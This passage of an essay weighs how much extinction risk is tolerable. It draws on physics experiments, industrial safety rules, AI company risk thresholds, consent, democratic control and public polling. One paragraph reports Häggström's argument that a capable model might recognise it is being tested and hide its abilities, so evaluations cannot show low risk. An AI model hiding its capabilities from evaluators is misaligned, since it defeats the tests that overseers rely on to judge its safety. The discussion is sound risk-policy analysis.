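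Reviewers can strengthen a safety case by making several separate arguments, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail. Mangano and Steven Giddings made three about black holes that the LHC might create. They argued that the black holes would evaporate almost at once, that any that survived would probably keep their electric charge and be stopped by ordinary matter, and that neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that we can still see. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The real figure is probably higher, since one deep mistake in physics could undermine more than one argument. CERN went ahead, and the LHC produced its first collisions in November 2009.

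### Samples from Mars

Engineers planning to bring rocks back from Mars have had to keep the chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle on Earth below one in a million. A European Science Foundation panel recommended this limit in 2012 for particles at least 0.01 micrometres across, which is small enough to cover virus-sized material. The panel could not derive the limit from a tolerable number of deaths, because nobody can calculate what a Martian organism would do here. One in a million is a common benchmark in safety regulation, and engineers can design to meet it, for example by using several sealed containers that would survive a crash landing.

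This limit applies to an accident, and most such accidents would presumably be harmless. An accident would be catastrophic only if the particle contained something alive that could survive on Earth, spread and kill people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the sample contains life and a one-in-10,000 chance that such life would threaten humanity if it escaped. A mission that just met the limit would then carry an existential risk of 10⁻¹². These two probabilities are invented, and someone who thinks they are much higher would need a stricter limit on releases.

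The problem of flawed analysis also applies to the containers. In 2004, NASA's Genesis capsule, which carried solar wind particles, hit the Utah desert at about 300 kilometres an hour because a sensor installed backwards kept its parachute from opening. A calculation showing that a container will fail only once in a million missions has to allow for such mistakes.

### Limits that tighten as deaths rise

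Regulators usually require large accidents to be rarer than small ones. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It derived this figure from the risk people were prepared to tolerate around Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where homes stood near large oil and gas installations.

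One can extend the criterion by dividing the permitted frequency by ten whenever the number of deaths is multiplied by ten. An accident that killed 500 people could then happen once in 50,000 years. For 8 billion deaths, the limit is

(1/5,000) × (50/8,000,000,000) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹² per year,

or once in 800 billion years, which is nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The expected number of deaths is the same throughout, at one per century.

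Kent made a similar calculation from British rules on radioactive waste, which did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of an event that would typically kill about five people. Scaled to the world's population, this gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. He then included future people, assuming that about 10 billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁷ lives and lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² per year.

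The British criterion and Kent's radiation rule come from the same country and use the same method of scaling, but their results differ by a factor of about 1,000, which is one reason to treat them only as illustrations. Neither regulator was thinking about extinction. The Canvey Island figure is the risk people would tolerate from a group of industrial sites that brought jobs and fuel, in a country that would survive the accident. Reducing the permitted frequency in inverse proportion to the number of deaths is also a choice. Someone who thinks society should be especially averse to large disasters could divide the frequency by 100 for every tenfold rise in deaths, which would lower the limit for extinction to about 10⁻²⁰ per year.

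The scaled limit also could not apply to all dangers combined, because the risk from asteroids alone is about 1,000 times higher. It makes sense only for a new risk that somebody proposes to create, and someone would have to decide whether it covers one laboratory, one company or a whole industry.

### Limits for AI

AI companies have mostly avoided stating a tolerable probability of catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be. For example, a company might decide that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points. A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as guiding an untrained person through making a virus. If the model can do it,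 the company must add safeguards before going ahead.

American aviation regulators want failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one-in-10,000 chance of dying each year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million.

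Koessler and colleagues think AI companies should eventually work this way too, but they consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable. For now, they suggest choosing a risk threshold first and using it to set capability thresholds. A company would map the steps by which a model could lead to mass deaths, estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and require safeguards at that level. Setting the risk threshold first would keep the company from deciding what is acceptable only after seeing the results. They also warn that a strict numerical limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

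At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but allowed themselves to define these by model capabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, similarly requires companies that sign it to define tiers of risk in advance, based on what models can do, and to leave a safety margin. They may also use probability estimates, but the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

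The companies' own frameworks also rely mainly on capabilities. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, which rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The worst rating determined whether OpenAI could release the model. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion but kept the method. A "high" rating describes what a model may be able to do but does not include an estimate of how likely anyone is to die.

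Some people who build AI have described its danger more explicitly. The table compares the limits above with Hubinger's September 2026 estimate, taken here as a 10% risk of extinction over ten years.

| Limit | Largest chance allowed in ten years | How many times larger a 10% risk is |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit, for a single test | 3 in a million | 33,000 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in 100 million | 10 million |
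| British criterion, extended to 8 billion deaths | 1 in 80 billion | 8 billion |
| Kent's comparison with radioactive waste | 1 in 100 trillion | 10 trillion |

Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and other experts think it far too high. But even a risk 1,000 times lower would be more than 30 times Compton's limit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the objection that such judgements are too vague to act on. It argues that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* also lacked large statistical trials, and that decision-makers must use rough expert estimates when they cannot avoid a choice.

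The limits in the table are so strict partly because they don't include AI's potential benefits to people. Jones's cost-benefit models, which include longer lives as a benefit, allow risks above 25%.

### Showing that a system meets the limit

Suppose a government required each new AI model to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With only the record of past releases as evidence, it would need about 3 million releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the average risk was that low. The releases would also have to be alike, which successive AI models are not.

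Aviation regulators can approve a plane without waiting for 3 billion safe flight hours because engineers measure how often each part fails and work out which combinations of failures would bring the plane down. Investigators correct these models after crashes. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere could eventually measure how readily nitrogen fuses, but nobody knows of a similar measurement that would settle whether a powerful AI system will turn against people.

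Tests before release provide some evidence, but Häggström argues that they cannot show that the risk is very small. Developers cannot test a model in every situation it will encounter, and users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, so the tests can be trusted only if the model is not deceptive, which is one of the things they are meant to establish. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before releasing a model, and that they have so far failed to.

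A company that argues its AI is safe also has to allow for errors in its argument. Suppose it calculates a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, but there is a 5% chance that its reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the government's limit. To meet the limit, the company would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to about one in 10,000, or find an independent reason to think that people would survive if its reasoning were wrong.

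## Who should decide

A company that met a government's limit on extinction risk would still endanger billions of people who never agreed to the limit, most of them in other countries. Häggström begins his paper on AI with a smaller example. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and you refuse.

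Häggström dated the paper 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released its model GPT-5, and he compares the driver with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. A new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might also kill 8 billion people instead of four, and nobody can calculate the chance of that. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman an even stronger duty to hold back. The unknown probability is the weakest of his reasons, because an unknown risk may be tiny. It is harder to answer his remaining point, that the driver asks his passengers for permission while Altman has asked almost nobody.

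### Individual consent

Doctors also have to get consent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out, medical ethics lets a single patient, who is usually not an expert, veto a treatment. This works because the patient bears most of the consequences and other patients can still choose the treatment.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that informed consent cannot be extended to projects that affect whole populations. Nobody can say exactly who is affected, and each of those people would hold a veto. If each of 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 3,000. A rule that let the project go ahead despite a refusal would not be informed consent in Hansson's sense, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström).

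A universal veto would also block caution, because someone dying of a disease that advanced AI might cure could veto a pause.

Hansson also objects that consent comes too late, because people can only accept or refuse a finished proposal and have no part in working out the alternatives. The taxi passengers may want to take another bridge rather than jump the gap or wait. Similarly, people who would refuse a new AI system today might accept a slower project, or one that several governments supervised.

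These arguments show that individuals should not have a veto, but the lack of consent still matters. Unlike a passenger who dislikes the driver's plan, people can't get out of a risk to the whole planet. Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In 2025 he thought neither condition held. He adds that the companies would need this consent even if nothing went wrong, because their success would transform work and the rest of society.

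### Collective decisions

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers in the field, make the best-known argument for putting existential risk under democratic control. They object that the usual definitions already assume a particular idea of a good future. Many people would disagree with Bostrom, for example, that humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. His list puts that outcome in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

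"Democratising Risk" proposes separating four subjects. Scientists can study what causes global catastrophes and what makes extinction more likely, while how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are worth having are ethical questions. A supporter and an opponent of longtermism could then use the same estimate of the chance of extinction while disagreeing about how much to spend on reducing it.

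This separation works well for extinction, because people with very different values can agree on whether anyone is left alive. It works less well for a permanent tyranny, because nobody can estimate the chance of one without deciding which governments count as tyrannies. Cremer and Kemp accept that some research has to combine the subjects. Even with a perfect estimate of extinction risk, people would still have to decide how much of it to accept.

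Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to help decide how much existential risk is acceptable, partly because the people who study it are unrepresentative. Most work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires pay for much of their research. Cremer and Kemp would send policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies and then to a wider public for approval.

Cremer and Kemp also expect large, varied groups to make better decisions than a few experts. The Condorcet jury theorem is a simple version of this idea. If each of 1,001 voters independently has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two options, the majority has a 99.9% chance of choosing it. But if each voter has only a 45% chance, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. Voters also read the same news and follow the same parties, so their mistakes are not independent. Cremer and Kemp rely on more elaborate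 arguments about the benefits of diversity, but any of these may fail on a question as unfamiliar as the risk from superintelligence.

Cremer and Kemp's argument about safety is stronger. People who would die in a catastrophe have a reason to vote against policies that could cause it, and a varied group of citizens would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a utopia. Leaders who escape public control may be more dangerous. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which death tolls were higher where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the severity of the disasters.

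Elections alone do not provide this control. The United States was a democracy when it built the first atomic bomb in secret, and its president can still order a nuclear attack without asking anyone. Voters may also care too little about a remote danger. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight social issues, extinction came sixth. Democracy therefore seems better at preventing extreme sacrifices for survival than at making a country spend enough to reduce the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley would still limit governments to what their citizens are willing to pay for.

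Citizens' assemblies can give people more time and information than an election does. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) describes how a company or government could hand decisions to such assemblies in stages. At level 0, the organization decides alone. At level 1, an assembly advises it. At level 2, the assembly's decision takes effect unless the organization vetoes it under rules fixed in advance, and at level 3 the organization has no veto. At level 4, it also commits in advance to calling a binding assembly whenever a certain condition is met. At level 5, democratic bodies control when and how such decisions are made.

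An AI company at level 4 might promise not to train a model above a certain capability until an assembly had approved the risk. Experiments so far have been much more modest. Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to suggest and judge principles for an AI model, and later used one of the resulting clauses to train a released model. Ovadya and colleagues warn against making a poor process binding, because an uninformed or unrepresentative assembly could commit everyone to a bad decision.

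### Other countries and later generations

About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. If the same number voted in a referendum on whether to build superintelligence, 78 million people, less than 1% of humanity, would be enough to approve it. Their approval might settle the matter between the American government and its citizens, but it would not address Russell's complaint that people in India and Africa had no say in a quarrel that could kill them.

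A national vote has more authority when it lowers the risk to foreigners. A country can ban a dangerous experiment on its own territory without other countries' permission, just as the driver may decide alone not to jump the bridge. A country also has a better case for accepting a risk if refusing would expose everyone to a larger one, although a government that wants to win a race will be tempted to claim this even if it is false.

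Governments would need something closer to the world's approval to accept a new risk on its behalf. They could require a treaty backed by countries that contain most of humanity, including the countries that expect to gain least. This would be a poor substitute for asking people directly, because dictatorships may not represent their citizens' views. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn by lot from the whole world would have about 350 members from India and China combined and 40 from the United States. No such assembly has any power over AI today, and a powerful country could ignore one that did.

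Future people cannot vote, so posts created to represent them depend on the goodwill of living voters. Since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review and advise public bodies but cannot overrule them. Israel's parliament had a similar commissioner from 2001 to 2006 and then appointed no successor.

Giving future people votes in proportion to their numbers would go too far the other way. If there will be 10¹⁶ of them, they outnumber the living by more than a million to one, so whoever voted on their behalf would decide the outcome of every vote. That person would also have to decide whether it is good for possible people to be born, which philosophers disagree about.

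A representative with the power to delay would be easier to justify. They could, for instance, force a second vote a year after the first. Waiting would barely harm future generations, but some living people would die before they could benefit. A representative of future people should therefore not decide the timing alone.

### What experts and developers can decide

A taxi driver knows better than his passengers how the car handles, so they should listen to his estimate of the danger. But his skill does not entitle him to decide how much danger they should accept.

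AI experts don't have a reliable estimate to offer. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most people.

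The same problem affects surveys of experts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of people who fear an AI apocalypse. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Those experts may be underestimating the danger, or people who already worry may be more likely to study safety. Either way, a government could get a high or low estimate by choosing which experts to ask.

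Experts may also be answering a different question from the one a government needs to settle. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them about 24 dangers from AI. They thought that, if nothing changed, 18 of the dangers each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

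Developers know the most about their own systems, and they would die with everyone else if a system caused human extinction. But they would receive much more of the money and fame than other people if it succeeded. Someone who owns a large share of an AI company might accept a 2% risk of extinction for the chance of enormous wealth, while a farmer in Bangladesh who would get little of that wealth runs the same risk of dying.

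The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable. AI companies have largely made that decision themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because the company never states in its framework how much risk it would accept.

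*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that unless society has accepted a level of risk, developers can use the language of safety engineering for thresholds that nobody can check. It draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who asked how safe is safe enough. In 1969 Starr estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater in activities they choose, such as skiing, than in those imposed on them. If he was even roughly right, the risk developers will take for a project they love is a poor guide to what the public should have to bear.

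Competition can push developers and governments into taking risks that none of them wants. Suppose two countries could each build superintelligence, with a 20% chance of extinction if either does. For each country, winning the race is worth 10, losing it −5, extinction −100, and a pause by both 0. If its rival pauses, building has an expected value of −12, so the country should pause too. But if its rival builds, the risk of extinction is 20% whether or not the country joins the race. Staying out then has an expected value of −24, while joining with an even chance of winning has an expected value of −18, so the country should join.

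On these invented numbers, both countries prefer a pause, but each will keep to it only if it trusts the other. A country that puts the risk of extinction below about 9% would break the pause even if it trusted its rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) analyses this kind of choice and stresses that it depends on how dangerous governments believe AI to be. It argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a lasting moratorium more likely.

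### Companies setting their own limits

On 30 November 2026, two leading AI companies announced plans to restrain themselves. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026).

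The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

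Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller research projects would continue during the delay, and its rivals could keep working too. The estimate supports Altman and Brockman's view that companies need to act together.

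A shared limit needs a shared measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but raised objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. This kind of training, in which a model learns by receiving rewards for success, can make a model better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text.

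Kaplan's objections are about how to measure capability. Even with a better measure, the companies would still decide where to put the limit and what counts as an adequate safeguard. A limit the companies agree on is safer than letting each developer choose its own, but it still gives the public no say in the risks they are exposed to.

Governments had required much less. The European Union's AI Act required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a 2025 California law required the biggest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law set a maximum probability of extinction. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the EU's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

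### What the public would accept

Polls in the autumn of 2026 found widespread worry about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October, found that 64% of American adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

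A government can't work out from either poll what level of risk to allow. One person may be very concerned because they think the chance of extinction is 20% and would accept at most 5%. Another may think the chance is only 0.1% but refuse to accept more than one in a million. Both give the pollster the same answer, although the second person's limit is 50,000 times stricter. Someone who is not concerned may have an even stricter limit but believe that AI is harmless. People can also think AI is developing too fast because they fear for their jobs.

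Concern also depends on politics. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% for liberals and was 44% for conservatives. It is unlikely that only liberals had become less willing to accept risk.

Questions about policy come closer, but the answers vary with the wording. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found 64% support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is "proven to be safe". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone could agree with both positions, depending on what they count as proof of safety.

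An online poll that Public First ran for Politico in mid-September 2026 asked Americans whether they would let their country fall behind in AI to make the technology safer, or accept the risk in order to lead. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by a Russian state news agency, 43% chose safety and 37% chose to lead. But the question as reported did not specify the size of the risk, so the 37% might include people who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction but not a 1% chance.

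Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a 2025 Australian survey of 933 people that did state the risk. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay, though many of them would not live to see the benefits.

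These answers are far more cautious than Bostrom's arithmetic, which would allow a risk of up to 33% for 20 extra years of life. At a 1% risk, the bargain would add more than 19 years to an average person's life expectancy, without counting the benefits for the climate. People who refused it may have been thinking of their children, may have doubted that the benefits would arrive, or may object to gambling with other people's lives, whatever the odds. The survey asked about "catastrophic" risk, which need not mean extinction, so some of them might accept even less risk of killing everyone.

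If Australians voted on a limit for this bargain, and each voter preferred whichever proposal was closer to their own limit, the median voter's limit would beat any other. Since half of those surveyed rejected 1%, the winning limit would probably be about 1% or lower. People elsewhere might choose differently, and so might Australians after a few days in a citizens' assembly.

Häggström, who doubts that ordinary people would accept gambles like Bostrom's, had argued about such a vote with a reader of his blog. He said developers should at least ask people before setting "the world on fire". The reader would gladly accept a 1% risk of extinction if everyone could otherwise live well for 1,000 years, and warned Häggström not to take the result of a referendum for granted. The Australian survey partly supports Häggström, but it offered people 20 more years rather than 1,000, and even then only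 half refused.
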